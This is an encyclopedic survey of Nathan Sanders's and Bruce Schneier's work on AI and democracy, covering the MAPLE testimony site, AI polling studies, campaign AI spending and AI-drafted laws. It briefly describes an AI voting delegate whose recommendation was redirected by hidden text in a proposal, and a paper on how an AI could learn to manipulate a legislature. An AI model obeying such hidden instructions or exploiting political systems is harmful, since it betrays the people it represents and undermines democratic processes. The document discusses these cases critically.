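# Nathan E. Sanders on AI's effects on democracy and governance

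## Sanders's work and his main ideas

Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist who writes about how artificial intelligence affects democratic government, including elections, legislatures, courts, public agencies and the citizens who deal with them. He is affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University. His usual co-author is Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard's Kennedy School. Their main joint work is the book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). Since 2023 they have also published dozens of essays in newspapers and magazines, along with research on whether AI can predict how people will answer opinion polls.

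Sanders came to politics from astronomy. He received a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics from Harvard in 2014, according to the Belfer Center's talk notice *A New Future for Democracy*. By then he had co-founded Astrobites, a site that summarizes new astrophysics papers, in 2010, and ComSciCon, a series of science communication workshops for graduate students, in 2012, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Nathan Sanders*. He then led data science teams in film and media, at Legendary Pictures and WarnerMedia, and later in biotechnology. The Berkman Klein Center credits him with statistical work on long-term trends in mass public shootings.

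Sanders first worked on lawmaking as a science policy fellow in both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature, where he wrote a bill on the transparency of environmental data that is now law. While a Berkman Klein fellow in 2020–21, he began the project that best shows what he wants technology to do for politics.

### MAPLE and the problem of unseen testimony

The Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE) is a free website for reading and submitting testimony, the written comments that residents and organisations send to a legislative committee before it decides on a state bill. When MAPLE launched in April 2023, the legislature was exempt from the state's public records law and often decided matters in closed committee sessions, the Massachusetts news outlet CommonWealth Beacon reported. The Living Library's *MAPLE* adds that the legislature had no legal duty to disclose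 the testimony it received and very rarely did so. Even legislators could not easily find what the public had said about a bill, according to MAPLE's *Our Goals and Mission*.

Sanders had encountered the problem while campaigning for a law on sewage reporting. At the launch he compared the experience to "shadow-boxing", because some of the interests involved never put their position on the record, and an advocate cannot answer arguments made to the committee in private.

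A resident who uses MAPLE searches for a bill, checks its hearing date and reads what others have published about it. To respond, the resident opens a free account and writes testimony. The site then selects the recipients, normally the committee handling the bill and the resident's own representative and senator, and prepares an email. MAPLE's *The Basics of Testimony* stresses that the resident controls and sends this email. The testimony can also go into a public archive. MAPLE offers automatic translation in both directions, so a resident can write in another language and a legislator can read the testimony in English.

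Users can follow people and organisations on the site, but its founders left out the usual social media likes, follower counts and feeds that favour popular posts, as The Renovator's *AI Supports Legislation By the People, For the People* describes. The site uses AI to summarise bills in plain language for residents and to summarise testimony for legislators. The co-founder Matthew Victor, a lawyer, calls the second use "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting, since one official takes in what thousands of people have said.

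Sources disagree about what the project is called and who owns it. Lawfare's *Nathan Sanders* says he co-founded the "Massachusetts Platform for Public Engagement", but the project's site, its university partner and its fundraising page all use "Legislative Engagement", which is clearly the right name. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MAPLE* (2023) lists its parent as Code for Boston, a civic technology group whose volunteers wrote the software. NuLawLab's *The Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE)* describes the lab, part of Northeastern University's law school, as the project's incubator since 2022. The project's legal home was the Open Collective Foundation, which MAPLE's *Our Team* names as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that holds money for a project with no charitable status of its own.

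The project is small. Users submitted just over 400 pieces of testimony through it in 2023, and Open Collective's *MAPLE* records $5,894 raised in total, compared with the $50,000 hoped for to fund expansion in 2024. The balance there is now zero. More than half of the money went out in a single transfer labelled as a divestment, so the project may have changed its financial host rather than run out of money. Work on the software continues, and Good First Issue's *codeforboston repositories* shows a code change on 11 July 2026.

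None of this shows that testimony on MAPLE has altered a bill. At the launch, the journalist Mike Deehan doubted that a large amount of favourable testimony would move lawmakers, though he hoped it might move their constituents. The state Senate's rules have since changed to require committees to put testimony online, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2099* would oblige committees to provide it on request. But in Progressive Massachusetts' *Transparency Advocates Call out Legislature's Violation of Its New Rules*, campaigners complain that the House has left many bills in limbo despite its promises of openness. A volunteer archive remains somewhat useful as long as the official one is unreliable.

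### *Rewiring Democracy* and power amplification

MAPLE is based on the hope that citizens can use AI to gain influence relative to people who already have access to lawmakers. *Rewiring Democracy* applies this idea more broadly and examines how it might fail.

Schneier and Sanders define AI broadly in the book. In WRVO's *Nathan Sanders on the Campbell Conversations*, a public radio interview from January 2026, Sanders described it as any technology that takes over a cognitive function once exclusive to humans. That includes route-planning software as well as chatbots. Most of the newer cases depend on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Developers split the text into short pieces, often parts of words, and pass them through a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. At each point, the network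 assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate well.

A chatbot is a model of this kind set up for conversation. It picks a piece of text, adds it to the existing text and predicts again. One model can translate, summarise and draft because all these tasks can be done by continuing a text. It can also write fluent sentences that are false, because the basic procedure doesn't check whether they are true. Developers increasingly connect models to other software, so the models can take actions as well as write text.

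MIT Press published the 248-page *Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) on 21 October 2025. The first of its seven parts introduces AI and democracy, and the second covers politicians and elections. The next three cover the legislative, executive and judicial branches, the sixth covers citizens, and the seventh sets out how to make AI safe for democracy. On the book's web page, Schneier and Sanders expect AI's effects to run in different directions. For instance, legislators could use AI to write more detailed laws, leaving less to the executive, while regulators could use it to police companies that are used to evading the rules.

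What holds these cases together is the thesis of power amplification. In a *Lawfare* essay of December 2025, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2025), Sanders and Schneier wrote that AI "in theory amplifies the power of its users". Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI lets its user carry out cognitive work faster, in more places at once, over more subjects, or with more factors taken into account.
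2. A good deal of political power consists in such work: finding and persuading voters, drafting laws, judging claims, detecting corruption.
3. The technology does not fix the purpose. An insurer can build a system to approve medical treatment quickly or to refuse it.
4. AI therefore increases the power of whoever uses it, and its effect on democracy depends on who that is and what they want.

The obvious objection is that people start with unequal resources. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a review that Schneier reposted on his website, raises this objection using evidence from Schneier and Sanders's own book. They write that more efficient use of resources "especially benefits those with the most resources", and that the internet barely reduced the advantage of wealthy candidates. The reviewer concludes that lawmaking with AI will probably be the status quo "on steroids".

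The disagreement is over how much AI helps each side. Suppose a trade association can put ten units of effort into a bill and a tenants' group can put in one. If AI doubles what each can do, the ratio stays at ten to one while the gap grows from nine units to eighteen. If a cheap chatbot gives each side the same five extra units, the ratio falls to fifteen to six. If the association can buy a better model or run more copies, the ratio rises. The word "amplifies" covers all three cases. The levelling case does hold in some places. *How AI Could Save Democracy Instead of Destroying It*, a short and friendly review, notes the book's point that most campaigns have little money, so a first-time candidate may gain a great deal from tools that replace staff. The levelling case is weakest where money already buys influence on a large scale.

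Schneier and Sanders mostly accept the objection. They end their chapter on negotiating legislation by warning that AI will tend to concentrate influence in an elite "unless democracies take steps to inhibit that outcome". In the WRVO interview, Sanders called this concentration the central risk that AI poses to democracy. He contrasted it with the work of citizens' groups that already use AI to watch their governments, including one in Brazil that has used it to look for public corruption for about a decade. He added that many of the remedies, such as campaign finance reform, have little to do with AI. In their book, Schneier and Sanders also call for AI models under public control.

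The reply answers the charge of naivety, but with the "unless" in place, the thesis no longer predicts much. Whether power concentrates or spreads, the outcome can be attributed to the steps democracies took or failed to take. Those steps also have to pass through legislatures in which, by the authors' own account, wealthy industries have great influence. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* is hardest on this part of the book, which is also its shortest. The book's seven principles are that AI should be broadly capable, widely available, transparent, meaningfully responsive, actively debiased, reasonably secure and nonexploitative. The reviewer objects that adverbs such as "actively" and "reasonably" leave the demands undefined, and that the authors catalogue AI products without checking how well they work. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was much kinder in his *Review of Rewiring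 Democracy*, calling the book "valuable, wise, and balanced", but he too noticed how often it relies on "could", "should" and "must".

A second criticism concerns the book's second premise, that democracy is "an information system that translates individual preferences into group policy decisions". Eubanks (2025) called this premise "thorny" in the *Nature* review *AI Has a Democracy Problem*. Robert Diab, a legal scholar who reviewed the book in 2026, explained that democratic institutions also give people a place to disagree and to meet as political equals, and that some of their slowness is useful. Legislators often leave a clause vague on purpose because the vagueness made a compromise possible, so a drafting tool that removes the ambiguity may also undo the compromise. Diab's point means that an institution can process more information without becoming more democratic. It does not refute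 power amplification, since better tools still make a lobbyist stronger.

### The four S's

If AI amplifies some kinds of work more than others, it helps to know which. Schneier and Sanders offered a test in June 2025, in an essay for *The Conversation* that Schneier's site carries as *Where AI Provides Value*. They argued that people will use AI where it beats humans on at least one of four dimensions, even if it is less accurate or less fair:

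- **Speed:** AI does a task that people do well but too slowly, such as sharpening large numbers of satellite images.
- **Scale:** AI does in millions of places what a person can do in one. Their example is the targeting of online advertisements.
- **Scope:** one system covers more subjects than any single person could, if not always as well as a specialist.
- **Sophistication:** AI weighs more interacting factors than a person can follow, as AlphaFold2 does in predicting the shapes of proteins.

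AI is worth considering when a task is held back by a lack of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, but it adds little when the bottleneck is something else. There are also trade-offs among these four dimensions. With a fixed amount of computing power, for example, a developer usually gives up some sophistication to gain scale.

Summarising testimony is a reasonable use of AI. A legislator cannot hold a separate conversation with every constituent, and a staff member who can read fifty letters carefully may be unable to read five thousand. The main constraint is scale, followed closely by scope if the letters arrive in several languages. A rough summary is better than leaving the letters unread, provided someone checks whether it leaves out the unusual ones, which may be the ones worth reading.

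Using a chatbot to write legislative testimony mostly fails. It can produce a competent letter in seconds, but legislators have always had plenty of those. They have fewer accounts of personal experience, which a chatbot doesn't have. MAPLE advises residents to write their own text and explain why the issue interests them, because testimony works best when it is distinctive and comes from a constituent. Schneier and Sanders make a similar complaint about automatic suggestions in text messages, which save little time and make the messages somewhat less sincere. AI does help residents who have something to say but cannot write it in English, because it can translate their words.

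The test is a sensible way to forecast where AI will spread, but it is less reliable as advice because it assumes that the task is worth speeding up. In Diab's examples, delay is part of what makes the process work, and nothing in the four dimensions would flag that. Part of the essay is also out of date. It predicted that organisations would keep relying on human specialists for the best code, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This affects which tasks suit AI more than it affects the method for identifying them.

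### The three factions

Schneier and Sanders had explained earlier whose warnings about AI they trust. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorts the public debate into three camps and treats it as a contest over control and resources, expressed in technological terms.

They call the first camp the doomsayers, who fear that AI could destroy or enslave humanity and want policy to put that danger first. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among them. The essay links this camp to longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to how our actions affect the far future. The reformers want action on harm that is already happening, such as biased policing, discriminatory hiring software and badly paid data work. The third camp, the warriors, talk about national security and a race with China. The essay describes some of them as sincere and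 others as wanting public money or rules that would burden their smaller competitors.

Schneier and Sanders write that they agree with the reformers, but their own programme goes further than correcting biased systems. They want firmer limits on corporate power, more transparency and an AI public option, meaning a publicly run alternative to company products. They have kept to that order of priorities, and in a *Guardian* essay of July 2026 they described the concentration of wealth and power as society's greatest risk from AI.

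The essay is partly fair to people who worry about catastrophe. It grants that they are sincere, says that nobody should dismiss their scenarios out of hand, and reasonably demands that people who fear a future disaster also oppose present abuses. It also correctly notes that some of those issuing the warnings were building the technology at the same time.

But much of the case against them is guilt by association, with references to Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and remarks on climate change that the investor Jaan Tallinn is "widely believed" to have made. The argument that worries Hinton and Bengio gets almost no space. They fear that developers may build systems more capable than people, with goals that differ from the ones intended, and then be unable to correct them. People can care about that without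 accepting longtermism, because if it could happen within a few decades, most of the people at risk are alive today.

The essay relies on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that the danger will not be sudden and that there will be time to change course. This claim is central to the argument, but the essay gives it only one sentence. For Brooks to be right, the warning signs must be clear, and governments and companies must act on them. The essay's own pages on lobbying give good reason to doubt that they will.

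The question matters for the rest of Sanders's work because the idea that AI amplifies power assumes that its users control it. Sanders is concerned with who those users are, while people who fear catastrophe question whether anyone will stay in control. If their fears prove right, distributing AI more fairly would not be enough. Many of the measures that Schneier and Sanders favour, such as transparency during development and legal liability for companies, would address both concerns, so the essay's sharp division between the camps looks less useful than it may have seemed in 2023.

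## Elections, campaigns and the measurement of public opinion

In *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2023, Schneier and Sanders made some early forecasts about AI in politics that others could check. They argued that people were worrying too much about familiar dangers such as faked images and foreign propaganda, and proposed six milestones that would show AI changing politics in new ways. Each milestone had to be important, achievable fairly soon and visible when it happened. They left out AI swinging an election because elections have too many causes for anyone to prove that AI decided the result.

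| Milestone | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment submitted under an AI's own name | Open. *The New York Times* had already printed a letter under ChatGPT's name, but a newspaper is not a public body. |
| 2. A legislature adopts an amendment that an AI wrote | Partly met. The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a whole ordinance written by ChatGPT in 2023. The essay had small, discreet changes to bills in mind. |
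| 3. AI-written messages beat a campaign consultant's in poll tests | Partly met. Research puts AI about level with human writers. |
| 4. An AI creates a party whose human candidates win elections | Open. The Danish Synthetic Party, built around a chatbot, failed to get on the ballot in 2022. Japan's Team Mirai has won seats with the help of AI, but people founded it and decide its policies. |
| 5. An AI makes money by itself and donates to a campaign | Open. Hidden donations would make this hard to spot. |
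| 6. An AI achieves a coordinated policy goal in several jurisdictions | Open. |

The third milestone requires AI political messages to outperform human ones. The evidence on it comes from *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025), which mentions research finding that AI messages perform only about as well as human ones.

The essay set no dates, so none of its six milestones counts as missed. A bigger weakness, acknowledged near the end of the essay, is that most of them fail its own test of visibility. For example, a consultant whose slogan loses to a chatbot's has little reason to announce it. *Waiting for AI to transform politics*, a sceptical newsletter piece, listed the essay among coverage it described as mostly "semi-informed speculation". That was fair in 2023, but there is now better evidence, some of which Sanders collected.

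### Campaigns in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US election, many people feared that faked audio and video would mislead voters on a large scale. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, called that fear "rather quaint" in a year when the president was posting AI-made pictures of himself as the pope. In Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, they describe more ordinary uses from 2024, when congressional challengers used AI for robocalls, blog posts and podcasts.

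The Social Science Research Council takes a similar view of 2024. It lists real abuses, including Russian attempts at interference and a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote in a primary. But many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes, and the Council concludes that they did not affect the outcome of US elections. Nobody can really prove this, for the reason Schneier and Sanders gave in 2023 for leaving swinging elections off their list.

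Federal campaigns must itemise their spending. Schneier and Sanders searched these disclosures in September 2026 and report in *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI* that 523 federal candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors at least $17 million since 2020. Much of this spending has little to do with chatbots. AmplifAI, a company that sells automated text messages, received $4.7 million in the 2022 election cycle, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

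The big AI companies receive much less. At least 80 federal campaigns and committees have paid OpenAI a total of about $50,000 since 2024, and these buyers lean slightly Republican. At least 65 reported paying Anthropic in 2026, up from almost none, with nearly two Democrats for every Republican. Sanders and Schneier predicted in 2025 that a gap between the parties in AI use would widen. The disclosures suggest that the parties differ more in which company they buy from than in whether they buy. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, also describes heavy use in both parties, although Democratic groups get more complaints from supporters and unionised staff.

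Very few campaigns report buying tools for making synthetic media. Six paid the voice generator ElevenLabs about $1,400 in total, and five paid the image generator Midjourney about $1,600. The advertisements themselves suggest that deepfakes are a bigger issue than these payments indicate. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gave that count in early October. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

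These totals measure different things. The $137 million is spending on ads that contain some AI-made material, and presumably most of it went to running them. The campaign disclosures leave out what consultants, media firms and outside groups spend on AI. Schneier and Sanders think those groups account for most of the use, so they are right to treat their $17 million as a minimum.

Campaigns have good reason not to disclose their use of AI, since more than 70% of Americans said in a September 2025 Pew survey that they would think less of a candidate who used it to help write a speech. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The public can't see much of campaigns' other AI use. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59% of campaign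 professionals use AI to draft copy and 53% to make material for ads, but only 23% to target voters. A third work without any AI policy.

Schneier and Sanders may be too relaxed about AI's ability to persuade voters. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), had people talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

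The participants in those experiments, though, had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and voters who haven't agreed are harder to reach. Schneier, summarizing a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse of its models, describes influence operations that used fake journalists and invented personas to produce a lot of content but often drew little genuine engagement.

*Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* describes an AI tool that could read a volunteer's whole correspondence with a friend and draft a political message that sounds like a heartfelt note from the volunteer. The friend would probably read it, and might never know that software had chosen the argument. This seems more worrying than the faked videos of 2024, because it uses a relationship the voter already trusts. A disclosure rule for advertisements wouldn't cover such a message.

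### AI polling

Campaigns also want to know what voters think, and this is becoming harder to find out. Berger, Schneier and colleagues, in *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay that Sanders co-wrote, cite Pew figures showing that 36% of the people it phoned in 1997 agreed to talk, against 6% by 2018. AI polling means asking a language model to predict how people would answer a survey, instead of asking the people. The usual method has five steps:

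1. The researcher picks a question that a large human survey has already asked, so that there are real answers to compare with.
2. The researcher describes a type of respondent, for example a moderate, non-white woman aged 45 to 60.
3. The model answers as if it were that person. The researcher repeats this many times for each type.
4. The researcher adds up the answers, giving each type its proper share of the population.
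5. If the totals match the human survey well enough, the researcher tries the method on new questions.

This can work because models learn from text by millions of people, and that text contains patterns linking kinds of people to opinions.

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) ran an early test of AI polling with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They took seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided people into 80 types by ideology, age, gender and race, and had the model answer each question 100 times for each type. Each answer gave a numerical score for the person's position, followed by a short letter to the editor defending it. The 56,000 answers cost about $18 in total.

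The model was good at predicting how opinions differ by ideology. Across five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, its average answers had a correlation of 98% with the human averages on a total abortion ban and 97% on approval of the Supreme Court. The lowest correlation was 67%, on importing prescription drugs. These figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because with only five groups, a model can score highly by putting them in the right order even if it gets the size of the differences wrong. On whether the police make people feel safe, for example, the correlation was 93%, but the model's averages were off by 38%.

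The model did much worse on age, race and gender. It missed that older Americans feel safer around the police and that younger ones are less keen on producing more fossil fuel. It also greatly exaggerated the difference between men and women on abortion. This was a hard test, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which such differences matter. But these are the differences a campaign would pay to learn about, since it can usually guess what liberals and conservatives think. *Using AI for Political Polling* later described the results by age and gender as similar to those of real panels, which is a more favorable account than the study itself gave.

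The biggest error concerned Ukraine. The model's training text ended in September 2021, and the human survey took place after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. People in nearly every group supported American involvement. The model applied an older pattern and predicted that very liberal respondents would oppose it, with arguments that would have suited the Iraq war. Berger and colleagues propose giving each simulated person recent news from the sources a real person would read. That might help, but someone would have to guess which sources to use.

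In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used 84 questions from the same 2022 survey and 20 groups, formed from five levels of ideology, two genders and two racial categories. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini 20 times to answer as a single member of the group. Separately, they asked it directly what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

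Asking for the percentages gave a closer match in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases, or 77.3%. A simple example shows why. Suppose that 60% of a group supports a bill and 40% opposes it. Each time the model plays one member, it tends to choose the most likely answer, support, so after 20 rounds the result is 20 to 0. The model may well have learned that the group is divided, but no single answer can show that.

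| Invented group | Real split | 20 simulated individuals | Asking for percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60/40 | 100/0 (40 points off) | 55/45 (5 points off) |
| Nearly unanimous | 98/2 | 100/0 (2 points off) | 90/10 (8 points off) |

Gong and colleagues found that the older method, simulating individuals, did better in some cases where real people were nearly unanimous (second row), because the direct method tends to predict slightly too much disagreement. Simulated individuals also let a researcher ask follow-up questions, such as how a new argument would change someone's mind.

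With the direct method, the researchers could also partly predict the size of the error from the question and the group alone. A pollster could then use AI where the expected error is small and interview people where it is large. But the prediction was weakest for errors in a group's average opinion, which is what most clients care about most. It explained only about 27% of the variation in those errors.

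Several things limit the result. The survey came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023, so that text may include some of the results. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that it included the figures for each group, but they can't rule it out. The 2023 study didn't have this problem, and its model failed on the one question where circumstances had changed. GPT-4o-mini is an old, cheap model by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might do better, but their training text is also more likely to include the survey's results. The 2026 study also didn't test age, one of the weakest points in 2023.

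Other researchers are more sceptical of synthetic respondents. Gong and colleagues cite work by James Bisbee and others showing that simulated answers vary less than real ones, and studies finding that models represent minority groups less accurately and drift towards the views of educated, better-off people. Asking for percentages deals with much of the problem of low variation, but the study provides little evidence about the other biases because it sorts everyone into "white" and "non-white".

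*Using AI for Political Polling* predicts that AI will eventually fill in the survey, with humans answering only where the model is uncertain. This seems risky if it leads pollsters to interview far fewer people. Pollsters still have to notice when opinion has changed, and a model that has missed the change may be confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-3.5 was about Ukraine.

### Asking people instead

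AI can also help politicians put questions to actual voters. Schneier and Sanders's favourite example is Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a party. An AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream, and he finished fifth of 56 candidates. In 2025 Anno won a seat in the upper house of the national parliament and founded a party, Team Mirai, whose name means "future" (Schneier and Sanders, *Rewiring Democracy Now*, 2026). In February 2026 the party won nearly four million votes and eleven seats in the lower house (Schneier and Sanders, *Team Mirai and Democracy*, 2026).

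The party's AI interviewer asks voters about a bill and presses them for reasons. In one 40-minute session about shrinking parliament, it kept raising details of the electoral system. The voter objected that the real point was to show that parliament could reform itself. An ordinary poll would have recorded only a "yes", and a model predicting the voter's answer might never have found that reason.

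People can also propose changes to the manifesto, either by editing it on a website made for programmers or by talking to a chatbot that files the proposal for them. The first national manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, of which 190 came through the chatbot. It therefore accepted about 2% of the chatbot suggestions and about 80% of the direct edits, though many of the direct edits may have been small corrections.

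Anno knows that his users are not a representative sample, and says he uses the tools to discover views rather than count them. He also decides what goes into the manifesto. In 2026, when the major parties all promised to cut the sales tax, Team Mirai refused to back a cut and offered families a child tax credit instead. It is hard to tell whether that position came from listening to users or from the party's own view. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the party and two sympathetic authors, and the election result doesn't show how many people voted for Team Mirai because of its software.

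CrownShy, a company in Scotland, is building Comhairle, a platform for governments of any party. It combines existing open-source tools for finding agreement, holding online meetings and analysing comments. One chatbot answers participants' questions from approved material. Another interviews participants and turns what they said into short statements, which they can change or delete before others respond. Schneier and Sanders report that the Scottish government funds the work and gets a permanent licence to use it. In April 2026 a consultation of more than 1,000 residents began in South Staffordshire, England, to inform a local housing plan.

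Unlike a poll or a private interview, Comhairle puts citizens in contact with one another. *AI and the Future of American Politics* mentions research suggesting that AI can be at least as good as people at helping others find common ground. But whoever approves the background material has considerable influence over the discussion, and a tidy statement may lose what made someone's view unusual. The council can also ignore the result. In Taiwan, use of a government consultation site shrank after the minister who championed it left, and Anno concluded that people stop taking part unless they see results.

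Schneier and Sanders (2025) go furthest in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, where they imagine software that learns a person's political views, follows every issue on the ballot and votes on that person's behalf. Most people have no time to study dozens of ballot questions, so a proxy could give them a say on matters they now skip. They warn that it could also erode people's democratic instincts. Schneier, writing alone for Harvard's Ash Center, likewise expected much higher participation and less effort to understand politics.

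An AI proxy can also be manipulated. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes one made for shareholder votes, whose creator changed its recommendation by hiding text in a proposal where people couldn't see it.

The polling research points to another problem. A proxy that knows little about its owner will fall back on what similar people think. In the divided group above, 20 such proxies could all vote in favour, including the eight whose owners are opposed. Owners could prevent this by telling the proxy much more about themselves or by approving each vote, but that would bring back much of the work the proxy was meant to save.

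## AI in lawmaking, courts and public agencies

In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021, revised 2023), Sanders and Schneier asked what an AI would have to know about a legislature to manipulate it. AI hacking, an idea from an earlier essay by Schneier, means using AI to find moves that follow the rules of a social or political system but defeat their purpose, as tax loopholes do. Schneier wondered, for instance, whether an AI could discover gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, without being shown how.

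### Turning a legislature into numbers

Machine-learning models work on numbers, so a developer must first decide which parts of a legislature to record and how. Sanders and Schneier call this step featurization and sketch two ways to do it.

One is a graph, a network in which points represent actors, such as a senator, a lobbyist or a constituent, and lines represent relationships between them. A table lists facts about each actor, such as party, seniority and district. A grid with a cell for every pair of actors holds facts about their relationship, such as how often they communicate. A separate table records outcomes, such as whether a bill passed. After training on many graphs, a model could estimate a bill's chances in a given network, infer an undisclosed relationship, or predict a legislator's unstated position from those of close colleagues. It could also show which factors matter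 most. Gerrymandering would appear as a recurring pattern in how a map connects voters to districts.

The other is a sequence, an ordered list of events such as meetings, hearings and amendments. Each event *x* has a time and an outcome *y*, for example the bill's prospects at that point. The model learns to estimate the outcome from all the events so far. It could estimate how likely a sponsor is to withdraw a bill, or predict what will probably happen next. The sequence is better than the graph at showing how timing matters, but worse at showing who is connected to whom.

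Sanders and Schneier built neither model, and they knew of no dataset made for either one. Both models need labelled data, meaning past cases with known results. Sanders and Schneier estimated that predicting facts about actors would require data on hundreds of actors, while predicting outcomes would require thousands of complete network graphs. Congress has 535 voting members, but nobody has thousands of comparable networks with known results. Official records list votes, committee seats and co-sponsors but usually omit private conversations, a gap Sanders had encountered in Massachusetts before MAPLE.

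Large language models have removed part of this obstacle. Anyone can now give a model a bill, hearing transcripts and members' voting records as ordinary text and ask questions without first building a dataset. The revised paper anticipated this fairly well. It described the nearer threat as a person who uses AI to analyse documents and write tailored messages, rather than an AI that plans the whole attack. But a language model has no access to unrecorded conversations, and its information about a legislature can go out of date, as GPT-3.5's information about opinion on Ukraine did.

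AI has become very good at hacking software. According to Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in major programs and turns them into working attacks without expert guidance. An attacker can quickly tell whether a software attack works, but it may take years for a court to rule on a legal loophole. Sanders and Schneier suggest that an AI could practise on a simulated political system, but it would then learn the simulation's weaknesses, which may differ from those of the real legislature.

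They defend publishing the paper by analogy with responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher reports a flaw to whoever controls the system. They argue that in a democracy the public has that control. The analogy is a little strained. A researcher can warn a software company privately and wait for a fix, but nobody can warn a whole population privately, and legislatures don't release fixes the way software companies do. A better defence is that the paper combines methods already in print and contains no working tool, so it gave an attacker little.

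In the paper, Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that their safeguards have drawbacks. Checks and balances limit the damage from one corrupted institution, but they also give an attacker more targets. Openness helps the public notice manipulation, unless the attacker can manipulate public opinion too. A defensive AI could search for weaknesses before an attacker does, but it would have to resemble the attacking AI. Slower lawmaking might also help, but it would favour people who want nothing to change. Sanders and Schneier find some reassurance in how difficult politics is, since clever people with good data often fail at it.

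### Laws drafted with AI

Sanders and Schneier are much more relaxed about drafting bills with AI, which can be done openly, than about AI hacking, which is secret by nature. Drafting with AI requires no new procedure, since one legislator or assistant can simply start doing it, as Sanders and Schneier (2025) observe in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. Legislatures are already testing AI for searching databases, summarising meetings, researching policy and drafting text.

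Their fullest defence is a joint essay on Schneier on Security, *AI-Generated Law* (2025). They accept that AI makes things up but point out that people make drafting mistakes too, and that a single typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the US health care reforms in 2015. They add that lawmakers have always taken drafts from staff, interns and lobbyists. A lobbyist who supplies a finished text also chooses its details, so a legislator with few staff might gain some independence by starting from a chatbot's draft. Small governments might benefit in the same way. Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters but notes that Caribbean laws are often not available online. A chatbot may therefore have little information about the law it is supposed to amend.

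Porto Alegre's council unanimously passed the first known AI-written law, a modest ordinance about replacing water meters. Council member Ramiro Rosário used ChatGPT to write it. Sanders and Schneier approve, but object that he told nobody about the AI before the vote.

The United Arab Emirates has announced a far larger plan, in which its government says AI will regularly suggest changes to the law and speed up legislation by up to 70%. The Decoder reports that the plan would combine federal and local laws, court decisions and administrative data. According to a legal practitioner's account on Mondaq, the software would draft provisions, flag conflicts and forecast effects, and human lawmakers would keep the final say. The cabinet set up a federal office for the plan in April 2025. Sanders and Schneier think the promised 70% misses the point, because drafting rarely holds up a law. People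 still have to bargain and agree, even in a federation of monarchies that doesn't directly elect its legislators.

They end the essay by asking Emirati residents to hold the government to its promise of online platforms for public input. A commenter compared this to asking for a pony, since autocrats have no incentive to give power away. The commenter has a point, because the essay itself argues that AI would give hereditary rulers better tools for imposing what they already want.

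The US Virgin Islands, which don't yet have a constitution, show how little drafting speed can matter. In September 2026 Sanders and Schneier presented the territory's constitutional convention as a real-world example of AI helping to write a constitution, according to Schneier on Security. The territory first tried to write one in 1964, and St. John Tradewinds' *Sixth Constitutional Convention Completes First Step in Drafting a Document* explains that each attempt has had to satisfy both the islanders and the US Congress. Delegates finished revising the current draft in January 2026. Simon (2026) reports that their constitutional adviser warned in May that unclear language on rights could bring federal objections and lawsuits. The Virgin Islands Sixth Constitutional Convention (2025) had already asked to move its deadline from October 2025 to February 2027, with a referendum in July 2027.

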